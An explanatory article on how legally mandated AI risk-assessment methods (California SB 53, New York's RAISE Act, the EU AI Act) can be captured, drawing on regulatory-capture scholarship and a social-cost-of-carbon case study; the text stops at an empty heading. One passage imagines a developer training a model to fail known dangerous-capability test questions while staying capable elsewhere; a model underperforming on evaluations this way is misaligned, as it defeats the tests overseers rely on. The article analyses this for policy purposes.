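# Political capture of legally mandated methods for assessing AI risk

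## Assessment methods fixed by law, and where AI law fixes them

Many laws that control a hazard, from car exhaust to bank failure, also prescribe how to assess it. A mandated method is a procedure for assessing risk that a statute, a regulation or an officially recognised standard requires or rewards. The method can determine whether a product goes on sale or how much capital a bank must hold, so companies, governments and campaigners all have reasons to influence it. Capture occurs when an interested party steers a mandated method away from its public purpose and towards that party's interests. Legislators in Europe and the United States now require risk assessments of advanced artificial intelligence, but much of the method for those assessments does not exist yet.

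Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the method of counting computation can decide whether the law covers a model. The law applies to "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to the statute's text, reproduced in the legal database AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes. (Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are further rounds of training that adapt a model after the main run.) Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total under California's rule is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies. If a rule with the same aim and threshold counted only the original run, the total would be 0.7 × 10^26 and the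 law would not cover the same model.

### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

An assessment estimates what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The later decision to release the product, restrict it or keep it off the market also depends on benefits, costs and how much danger people will accept. SB 53 lists these steps separately. A large frontier developer (one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year) must describe how it assesses whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies mitigations based on the results, and how it reviews those assessments and mitigations when it decides on deployment.

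In practice the steps overlap. The legal scholar Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, warns that risk regulation can "cloak" policy decisions as technical ones. If a developer calls a model dangerous when it completes half of a set of hacking tasks, lowering that threshold to a fifth changes how much danger the developer will tolerate before it acts, even though it looks like a change to a measurement. The vocabulary is also unsettled. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, reserve "evaluation" for empirical tests of whether and how often failures occur. They treat what an organisation will accept as part of "risk assessment", so on their usage a company makes some of its policy decisions before anyone runs a test.

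### The choices inside an assessment

A method choice is any decision in an assessment that can change its result. Nearly every assessment involves the same eight method choices. SB 53 fixes some of them and leaves others to the developer.

| Method choice | What it settles | In SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which hazards and harms count | Help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control. Lawful federal activity does not count |
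| Baseline | The situation against which to measure the risk | Information already public, in similar form, from a source other than a foundation model does not count |
| Data | Which evidence goes in | Left to the developer |
| Parameters | The values in the calculation, such as an assumed likelihood or the number of attempts a tester makes | Left to the developer |
| Measure | The unit of the result | People killed or seriously injured, or dollars of property damage, in a single incident |
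| Threshold | Where a duty or prohibition begins | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion for a "catastrophic" risk; the developer sets its own capability thresholds |
| Tester | Who carries out or checks the assessment | The developer, which must describe how it uses third parties |
| Rule for revision | Who may change the method, when, and with what explanation | The developer reviews its own plan yearly; a state department reviews the law's definitions yearly |

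Under the exclusion in the baseline row, the law disregards a model's expert help with a pathogen if a textbook offers substantially the same information. The exclusion does not apply if only a rival company's model offers that information, because the public source has to be something "other than a foundation model", meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose model. Without those words, each developer could have compared its new model with the ones already on the market, and almost no single release would have added much risk by that measure.

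The choice of measure can also exclude a harm with little notice. A one-sentence section of New York's law excludes a fall in the value of shares from damage to property (New York State Senate, 2026). An AI-enabled attack that cut a company's market value by $5 billion and destroyed $100 million of equipment would therefore not meet the law's $1 billion damage threshold. It would qualify only if it also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

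SB 53 does not specify data or parameters, which can matter as much as the elements it does specify. El Filali and Bedar point out that a model may fail dramatically on a test whose prompts do not match the format of its training, and that even small details such as text spacing can change a score a lot. A tester who wanted a model to score low on dangerous capability would therefore have many innocent-looking ways to get that result.

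### How firmly a law can fix a method

Laws differ in how many of these choices they settle and in who settles the rest.

The firmest way to fix an assessment method by law is to write a number into the statute, because then only the legislature can change it. The AI example is the training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which New York and Illinois have adopted along with California's rule for counting them. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

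Officials draft agency regulations and can revise them without a new statute. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act authorises a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to adopt rules as needed to implement the Act. It is unclear how far that power extends to assessment methods. The clause mentions extra reporting and publication requirements but not how a developer should test a model.

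A legislature can also delegate the choice of method to a standards body. The EU AI Act does this for "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in education and the justice system. CEN and CENELEC, two European standardisation organisations, are writing harmonised standards for these systems at the European Commission's request, with industry taking part. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. It may ignore the standard, but then it has to show compliance another way, so the standard tends to become the method used in practice.

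A recognised code works similarly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the AI Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and many other products. The code gives providers of those models detailed guidance on how to meet their obligations.

A clause that points to the state of the art is looser still. Article 55 of the AI Act, as El Filali and Bedar quote it, requires some model providers to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" in their evaluations. Such a clause keeps pace with the field without an amendment, but nobody can look the method up, and if a company and a regulator disagree about it, someone has to decide whose practice represents the field. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed bill (a stage before the final text),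 similarly requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any.

The loosest requirement is that a developer follow its own published plan. California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law lists ten topics the framework must cover, from capability thresholds to the security of the model's files, but leaves the content to the company. New York's law is slightly more demanding because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. If a developer breaks its own framework, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that promises little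 is less likely to violate its framework, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Federal documents could supply part of a state's assessment method. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on reporting serious incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that follows the designated document then satisfies the state's reporting duty. The engrossed Illinois bill goes further and would treat compliance with a designated federal document as compliance with the whole Act, as long as the document also requires equivalent independent audits. Because a guidance document needs no vote in Congress, a federal agency could write much of the method by which a developer satisfies Illinois law, if Illinois officials accept the document as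 equivalent.

### What is in force in December 2026

According to the law firm CMS (2026), the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act days before that date to postpone them. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

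The AI Act's high-risk duties were delayed in large part because the assessment method was missing. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several harmonised standards would arrive only by April 2027, and that some governments wanted to freeze parts of the Act because companies could not comply without clear benchmarks. The Commission first proposed, in a November 2025 draft described in IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, that the duties begin only after it had confirmed that standards, guidelines or similar support were available. High-risk systems in listed fields of use would have had six months from that decision, and systems under product law twelve. The draft also set final dates, but until then slow work on the standards would have postponed the duties. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead, which removed that incentive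 to delay the standards but still gave the industry at least sixteen extra months.

In the United States, the binding law is state law. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6, and lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but that standard may prove fragile. An executive order of December 11, 2025, directs federal agencies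 to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

Many federal executive actions and bills concern who should assess a model, which is the subject of the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government early access to their top models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) says that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that the result works like licensing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counts three major proposals in Congress, all of which would create a regulator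 in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main source of the method |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Applies since 2 August 2025 | State-of-the-art clause; voluntary code of practice |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Harmonised standards, still incomplete when the EU set the new dates |
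| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Compute number; developer's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | The same, plus a power to make rules |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | The same compute number and framework duty, plus a yearly independent audit |
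| US voluntary framework | Executive order of June 2026; no statute behind it | Arrangements between government and companies |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Proposed | Federal evaluations, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Proposed | Federal evaluations; approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Federal evaluations, with government evaluators inside companies |

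### How much of the method is still unwritten

Apart from the compute line, the right-hand column contains very little that a tester could carry out. El Filali and Bedar find the same pattern across jurisdictions, with regulators treating evaluation as indispensable but not naming benchmarks, metrics or procedures. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, calls for documented test sets and metrics but does not prescribe how much testing is enough. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI calls for evidence of credibility suited to the context of use but sets no fixed performance thresholds.

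SB 53 has the same gap in its definition of catastrophic risk. It requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but attaches no probability to either word. A developer could read "material" as one chance in a hundred or one in a million, and the statute provides no test for whether a risk meets either threshold. Illinois adds an auditor, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor confirms that a company has complied with its own standards.

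Some of this restraint is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as trusting the companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their risk management while public bodies verify what they claim. The report lists the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law. (Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in that choice, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives developers' incident reports.) Another reason for the restraint is that the science is immature, so a legislature that wanted to prescribe a full method today would have trouble finding one. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and sees little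 agreement on the key risks.

### Why fix a method at all

Legislators give comparability as the reason for fixing assessment methods in law. In SB 53's findings, they say that developers' voluntary reporting is not consistent enough to protect the public, and call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law achieves this only in part, because it standardises the headings of the reports but lets each developer set its own thresholds. Two companies can therefore both announce that a model is below the danger level and mean quite different things.

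A fixed method also lets people plan. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will cover it, and how simple that is to determine. The European governments that wanted a freeze were also arguing that people need a fixed method in order to plan.

The last main reason to fix a method in law is to limit officials' discretion. If a statute sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and specifies how to count them, a regulator has much less room to excuse a favoured company or pursue a disfavoured one than under a phrase like "state of the art". California's review criteria also tend to reduce discretion, since they favour definitions that people other than the developer can verify. The drawback is that an error in a fixed method binds everyone until somebody changes it. El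 Filali and Bedar think prescriptive rules for AI evaluation would be fragile and soon obsolete, and the Carnegie report warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. California's yearly review is a partial remedy, but it also gives every interested party a regular occasion to argue for a different definition. When the department considers one, the statute requires it to take input from industry, academics, the open-source community and government bodies.

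## What counts as capture of a method

An AI company does not capture a method merely by asking California's Department of Technology to recommend a narrower definition of a frontier model. The department can refuse, and the narrower definition might be better. Scholars have argued for fifty years about what more a critic must show to call the outcome capture.

### From bought regulation to a standard of proof

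The modern idea goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, because the state can do things that companies cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out new rivals. (The phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.)

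One of Stigler's examples was a technical limit, the maximum weight of trucks. Every American state had such a limit by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight away from the railroads. Stigler found lower limits in states where railroad hauls were short and trucks threatened the railroads most. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains, although the truck does the same damage to the road in both cases. Stigler also found higher limits in states with better roads, as one would expect if officials were protecting the roads. The factors in the comparison explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

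By 2006 theorists had added many more routes to influence. In *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó (2006) reviewed models of lobbying with information, of coercive pressure, and of "revolving doors", where officials take jobs with the firms they regulated, but called the evidence scarce. Moss and Carpenter, in the *Conclusion* to a later book on the subject, thought this was still broadly correct.

In the introduction to the same book, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars had been diagnosing capture from motive or benefit alone. They quote the economist Roger Noll on why benefit is such weak evidence: every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They define capture as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, by the intent and action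 of the industry itself. To prove it, a critic needs three things:

1. an account of the public interest that is "defeasible", meaning that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the interested party;
3. deliberate action by that party, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Some famous cases of capture look weaker by this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come to see things the railroads' way. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of capture, proves only that one interested observer predicted it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, a decision historians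 commonly attribute to the quiet influence of established broadcasters. Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the broadcasters had applied improper pressure, and every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, wanted the same decision.

The standard may be too demanding. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss think this case comes closest to full proof of capture, yet even here they find evidence of the airlines' action and intent hard to find. If the best-known example doesn't quite meet the standard, some real capture will go undetected. They accept this because they believe false accusations are far more common.

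The first and third requirements cause the most trouble in practice. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to measure the public interest by the repeated decisions of democratic majorities or by the calculations of welfare economics. Carpenter has since suggested, in ProMarket, that a statute's intent could serve as the measure. That works well for many mandated methods, because the law states a purpose and an agency or standards body later picks the method. It works badly when the legislature writes the method into the statute, as with many of the truck limits, because the same interests may have shaped both the purpose and the method.

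Proving influence requires showing what the officials would have done without it, as Engstrom (2013) stresses. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, adds that influence, unlike lobbying, cannot be observed. Whether industry benefited also depends on the baseline. Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to impose billions of dollars in costs instead of tens of billions. That industry is better off than under the stricter rule but worse off than with no rule.

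The effect of a change is easier to measure in a method than in other rules, because an analyst can usually rerun the assessment with the old number and see exactly how much the result differs. This doesn't show who caused the change, but it can show whether the result shifted enough to need explaining.

### The standard on invented cases

Suppose a law requires developers to test whether a model can help an attacker break into computer networks, and leaves the method to a regulator. In the regulator's draft, the tester gives the model 100 attempts at each task, and a single success marks the model as dangerous. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of being caught. The developers lobby for five attempts, which would cut the chance to about 10%. Real attackers can retry as often as they like, so a large number of attempts better serves the law's purpose. The regulator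 agrees to five without giving a technical reason, although its staff objected, and a company explains in a leaked memo that five attempts would let the next model through. This counts as capture because the case has an account of the public interest, a shift away from it, and deliberate action that plausibly caused the shift.

Now suppose that nobody lobbied, and the regulator took the number five from an academic benchmark without noticing that it suited a different purpose. The developers gain exactly as much as before, but this is an honest scientific error. It could become capture later if the regulator discovers the mistake and the developers fight to keep it. Their action may then explain why the bad number survives, though not where it came from.

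In another version, the legislature debates the cost of testing in public and votes for five attempts to spare developers the expense. Most people would call that an open political choice, and voters can punish it. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to meet their definition than deregulation by an agency, but they do not rule it out, since firms can capture legislatures too. A recorded vote is good evidence against capture if legislators first heard an honest account of what five attempts would miss. It is much weaker evidence if the clause was inserted at a company's request and nobody explained it.

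A developer could also leave the rule at 100 attempts and game the test by training its model to fail the known questions while staying just as capable elsewhere. Because the test itself is sound, the remedy is new questions and a penalty, whereas the remedy for a captured method is to change the method and perhaps how officials choose it. Gaming and capture can occur together, for instance when a company games a test and also lobbies to stop the regulator from replacing the questions.

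Industry expertise is the hardest of the four lookalikes to distinguish from capture, because both reach the regulator through the same meetings. Suppose the developers show the regulator logs of real attacks in which hardly any attacker tried more than 60 times, and the regulator checks the logs against an independent source and settles on 60 tries. The chance of catching the model falls to 70%, which suits the developers, but the regulator has learned something true about the hazard. Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter discuss, argues that officials in complex fields may have to rely on industry's information in ways that favour industry, and that the public may still do better than under a ban or no regulation.

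If the logs were selective and the regulator never checked them, the move to 60 attempts could be mild capture. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the rule still leaves the public better off than no rule, and strong when abolishing or wholly replacing the rule would serve the public better. A test that still catches 70% of such models is probably worth keeping, but one that catches 10% might do net harm if buyers and officials treat a pass as proof of safety.

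Lobbying and profit are not enough to show capture, because the industry's preferred method can also be the best one. A regulator might plan to measure biological risk with a multiple-choice exam on pathogens, which eight of ten current models would fail because they answer too many questions correctly. Developers lobby hard for a trial instead, comparing volunteers who have the model with volunteers who have only a search engine. The regulator agrees, the trial flags only three models, and five more go on sale. But the law, like California's SB 53, is concerned with help beyond what is already public, and only the trial measures that. The change is not capture because it does not shift the method away from the public interest.

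### Why methods are easy to capture

Stigler's account of voters explains much of the danger. When a policy harms each person slightly, finding out about it and fighting it isn't worth the effort for any of them, while those who gain a lot will organise. Suppose a change in a test saves five companies $40 million each and costs 330 million people a dollar each in expected damage. The public loses $330 million so that the companies can save $200 million. Nobody will read a 200-page testing protocol to save a dollar, but each company can afford a team of specialists to argue for the change.

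Technical content makes this worse, because many people may have a view on whether dangerous models should go on sale, but very few have one on how many attempts a model gets at each task. The people who lose out may also never find out, because a method that understates a risk produces a reassuring report, and the harm may come years later or not at all.

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) describes how the volume of information sent to an agency can have the same effect. She blames Congress and the courts for failing to make anyone filter it, so that participants do best to send too much. According to Wagner, some of the legal doctrines responsible were meant to make decisions more open, but have instead encouraged participants to overwhelm agencies with complex material until only well-informed insiders can follow the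 process. This is not always capture on Carpenter and Moss's standard, because a company that files 3,000 pages out of legal caution has not set out to distort the rule, even if the volume drives everyone else away.

Officials may also approve an argument because they cannot refute it and do not want to admit that they can't. Hakenes and Schnabel (2013) modeled this mathematically after the financial crisis, in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*. In the model, a bank is either sound or risky, and the regulator cannot tell which. The bank pays to draw arguments at random, some for tighter regulation and some against it. It can discard those in favor and show the regulator only one against.

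In the worked example, 80% of a sound bank's balls are green, compared with 20% of a risky bank's. The regulator starts out thinking the bank is equally likely to be sound or risky, and will leave it alone once the chance that it is sound reaches 60%. In the first case, the regulator understands everything but accepts only arguments above a certain level of complexity, which makes an acceptable argument harder to find. About 99% of sound banks still produce one, but so do about 66% of risky banks. An acceptable argument raises the regulator's confidence that the bank is sound only from 50% to 60%, because a risky bank can often keep looking until it finds one.

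Hakenes and Schnabel then add a less able regulator, who cannot see the colour of the more complicated balls. This official's future salary depends on appearing able, so the official accepts the argument rather than admit to not understanding it. The more sophisticated the bank is, the more often this happens and the worse the decisions become. Nobody takes a bribe, and the official may want to do the right thing. The result is theoretical, with no data on how often real officials behave this way. But the incentives it describes are not unique to banking, and an official who has to judge an AI developer's evaluation may well face them too.

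These conditions make capture possible but not certain. Schneider, Strahan and Yang (2023), in *Bank Stress Testing*, thought capture of the Federal Reserve's tests of large banks was plausible for these reasons: the banks bear most of the costs and benefits, and the rules are complex and opaque. Apparently to their surprise, their results suggested that the tests had served the public interest.

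### What two studies of AI policy found

Researchers have begun to look for capture in AI policy, so far mostly by cataloguing how companies try to influence it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were in the United States, and four interviews were in the EU and Britain. The interviewers showed the experts a table of channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

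| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials attend to | 15 |
| Advocacy: taking a direct part in policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over researchers, who then influence policy | 10 |
| Information management: shaping what officials know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials defer to prestigious companies | 7 |
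| Media capture: influence over press coverage | 7 |

The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how often companies use it or whether it works. The list on the table may have prompted some of the answers. The researchers chose experts partly for convenience and approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviews took place before any of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois had passed.

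Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured at that point, although many worried about the industry's influence. They also disagreed about what the public interest was, and named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. This disagreement makes the first part of the standard of proof hard to meet. One of the few examples involving a method came from a researcher at a European think tank, who described industry attempts to raise the compute threshold in the EU AI Act so that it would cover fewer models.

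In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, then marked each one they found in 100 news articles. They used 25 of the articles to check the list and 75, all from Reuters, to measure how common each mechanism was. They found 249 instances. The most frequent categories were influence over public debate and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The argument that most often accompanied these mechanisms was that regulation stifles innovation.

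The figure of 249 is not a count of captured rules, since a company can break a privacy law without rewriting it, and an executive who tells a reporter that regulation stifles innovation may persuade nobody. Reporters also write more about conflict than about technical committees, so news articles are a poor place to look for the capture of a testing protocol. Birhane and colleagues say that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs, which makes it harder to accept their conclusion that policymakers should treat the extent of capture as an emergency. Their list is more useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for.

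### Are strict safety rules themselves a form of capture?

Both studies mostly concern companies that want weaker rules, a form of capture that Carpenter and Moss call corrosive. Some critics of AI regulation see the opposite danger. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the companies that already dominate it. The benefits of a badly designed restriction go to a few incumbents while the costs are spread thinly, so companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. In AI policy, people often extend this argument to leading laboratories that call for safety laws, and to the campaigners who support them.

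Compliance costs can favor large developers. Suppose a law requires an annual audit that costs $5 million. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion and 10% for a rival with $50 million. The large developer might welcome the audit for that reason alone. But Dickinson's argument, like Stigler's, is about incentives, and a motive alone doesn't prove capture. Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar case, in which large textile firms stopped asking for changes to an American workplace standard on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi took this as a sign that the standard was keeping out newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, legislative gridlock or broad public support could also explain why the firms stopped asking.

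The AI laws now in force do not fit the accusation of capture very well. SB 53 applies its framework duty only to large developers, so incumbents bear that burden and small challengers do not. A critic could still be right about a particular method, such as a mandatory test that only the largest laboratories can afford to run. To prove it, the critic would have to show that a cheaper test would protect the public equally well, that a laboratory worked to get the expensive one adopted, and that officials would otherwise have chosen differently.

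Defenders of safety rules often reply that the accusers have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations from the industry, and their examples include statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm has since helped form a political fund that, as Birhane and colleagues report, has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Such interests are a reason to check the accusation carefully, but they don't refute it, just as a laboratory's commercial interest doesn't prove it. A better reply is that most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about rules that were too weak or missing, although the group was small and included no AI developers.

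Campaigners who don't sell AI can also capture a rule. Carpenter and Moss note that activists may value safety more than the public does. Activists may also gain funding or influence from a strict method, and an organisation that sells model testing gains customers if the law requires outside tests. A critic who alleges capture still has to say how much safety the public wants. Surveys help a little. Birhane and colleagues cite one in Britain in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. But nobody can work out from a general wish for stronger regulation whether a model should get five attempts at a task or 100.

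Carpenter and Moss say that there is no capture unless the industry "actively and knowingly" pushes regulation away from the public interest. Read strictly, this excludes a campaigner who sincerely believes that a very strict test will prevent a catastrophe, and an executive who sincerely believes that a lax one will speed up cures for disease. Probably most people on both sides of AI policy believe what they say, so almost nobody would meet this definition. It seems more workable to ask whether a party deliberately sought a change to the method, whether it stood to gain, and whether the change moved the method away from the law's purpose. An investigator can look for evidence of all three in drafts, correspondence and test results without deciding what anyone believed.

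## How a technical choice can decide the result: the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm that one more ton of carbon dioxide causes. It covers effects such as lost crops, property damage from natural disasters and the cost of heating and cooling (Congressional Research Service, *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, 2025). American agencies began using it in 2008 to value rules that cut emissions. Successive administrations published their figures along with the choices behind them, so outsiders can test how much each choice changes the figure.

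### From a ton of carbon to a verdict on a rule

Under an executive order from the 1990s, agencies must assess the costs and benefits of every significant regulation and, as far as the law allows, adopt it only if the benefits justify the costs. In 2008, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about fuel economy standards that the government could not value cuts in carbon emissions at zero just because estimates of their value varied. Agencies then started to multiply the tons of emissions a rule would prevent by the social cost of carbon and add the result to the rule's other benefits.

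Suppose a rule costs $2 billion, saves drivers $1 billion in fuel and prevents 20 million tons of emissions. It breaks even if preventing a ton is worth $50. At $21 a ton, the official figure in 2010, the rule has a net cost of $580 million. It has a net benefit of $20 million at $51, the figure by 2016, and $2.8 billion at $190, the 2023 figure.

Close calls like this were rare in the early years. *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?* (Hahn and Ritz, 2015) examined 53 official cost-benefit analyses from 2008 to early 2013. Fifty showed a net benefit, and almost all of those would have done so without counting carbon. The other three showed a net cost even with carbon included. More than half of the policies set energy standards for products such as dishwashers and electric motors, which presumably pay for themselves through lower bills. Counting carbon changed the ranking of the alternatives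 in a few cases, though Hahn and Ritz could not tell whether this changed any decision. The central figure was around $20 in that period, and a figure of $190 would affect the results far more. The Congressional Research Service reports that the much lower values used after 2017 played a role in several decisions to repeal or weaken rules.

### The calculation in four steps

Economists calculate the social cost of carbon with integrated assessment models, which combine a climate model with an economic model. Researchers at the think tank Resources for the Future and other institutions developed one such model, GIVE, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used in 2023. The description here draws on *Calculating the “Social Cost of Carbon” with the GIVE Model* (Frei, Dayaratna and Gae, 2025), a critical study from the conservative Heritage Foundation.

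1. **Emissions.** The model projects population, economic growth and emissions for almost 300 years. It then runs the same future again with a small extra pulse of carbon dioxide, 100,000 tons in GIVE, in a single year.
2. **Warming.** A climate model turns both sets of emissions into temperatures. Much depends on the equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. EPA used a range of values with a median of 2.95°C.
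3. **Damages.** A damage function converts each temperature into dollars. GIVE counts harm to health, energy use, agriculture and coasts. The difference between the two futures is the damage from the pulse.
4. **Discounting.** The model converts each future year's damage into today's money, adds up the years and divides by the size of the pulse. If 100,000 tons cause $19 million of damage in today's money, the social cost of carbon is $190.

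Nobody knows the right values for many of the inputs, so the computer repeats the calculation 10,000 times, each time with values drawn at random from a plausible range. The official figure is the average of the results.

### Why the discount rate matters so much

Discounting applies compound interest in reverse. If *D* is the damage, *r* the yearly discount rate and *t* the number of years until the damage occurs, then

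present value = *D* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

For $1,000 of damage the formula gives these values:

| Discount rate | Damage in 50 years | In 100 years | In 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $372 | $138 | $19 |
| 3% | $228 | $52 | $2.71 |
| 7% | $34 | $1.15 | About a tenth of a cent |

The choice of discount rate matters greatly for the social cost of carbon because most of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide lies far in the future. Damage of $1,000 ten years from now is worth $820 today at a 2% rate and $508 at 7%. If the same damage is a century away, its value today is about 120 times higher at 2% than at 7%.

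Frei and colleagues defend 7% on the grounds that it is roughly what American shares have returned, after inflation, over the past two centuries. On this view a cut in emissions is an investment and should be compared with other investments. If $1.15 is invested in shares at 7%, it grows to $1,000 in a hundred years, so paying $138 today to prevent $1,000 of damage a century from now looks like a poor way to help people in the future. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that somebody actually invests the money, leaves it alone for a century and then gives it to the people who suffer the damage.

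*How the Trump Administration Is Obscuring the Costs of Climate Change* (2018), from the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University's law school, argues against the 7% discount rate. The institute, which supports using the social cost of carbon in policy, says a return on private investment is the wrong guide when one generation pays and another benefits. White House guidance from 2003, Circular A-4, set 3% and 7% as default rates, but the institute says these defaults were meant for effects over two or three decades and that the circular allowed other choices where the context differed.

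Uncertainty about the right discount rate is also a reason to use a lower one. Suppose 2% and 7% are equally likely to be right. The $1,000 is then worth either $138 or $1.15, which averages about $70, the same value a single rate of 2.7% would give. The midpoint of the two rates, 4.5%, would give only $12. At 7% the distant damage is worth almost nothing today, so the average depends almost entirely on the value at 2%.

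In 2023 EPA adopted Ramsey discounting, which ties the discount rate to economic growth. In its simplest form, the rate is *ρ* + *ηg*, where *g* is the growth of consumption per person, *η* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and *ρ* is how much less a person's welfare counts because that person lives later. With *ρ* at 0.5%, *η* at 1 and growth of 1.5%, the rate is 2%. If growth slows to 0.5%, the rate falls to 1%. Economists can forecast *g*, even if poorly, but they can't measure whether a child born in 2090 should count for less than one born today, so choosing *ρ* requires an ethical judgment.

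### Whose damage counts

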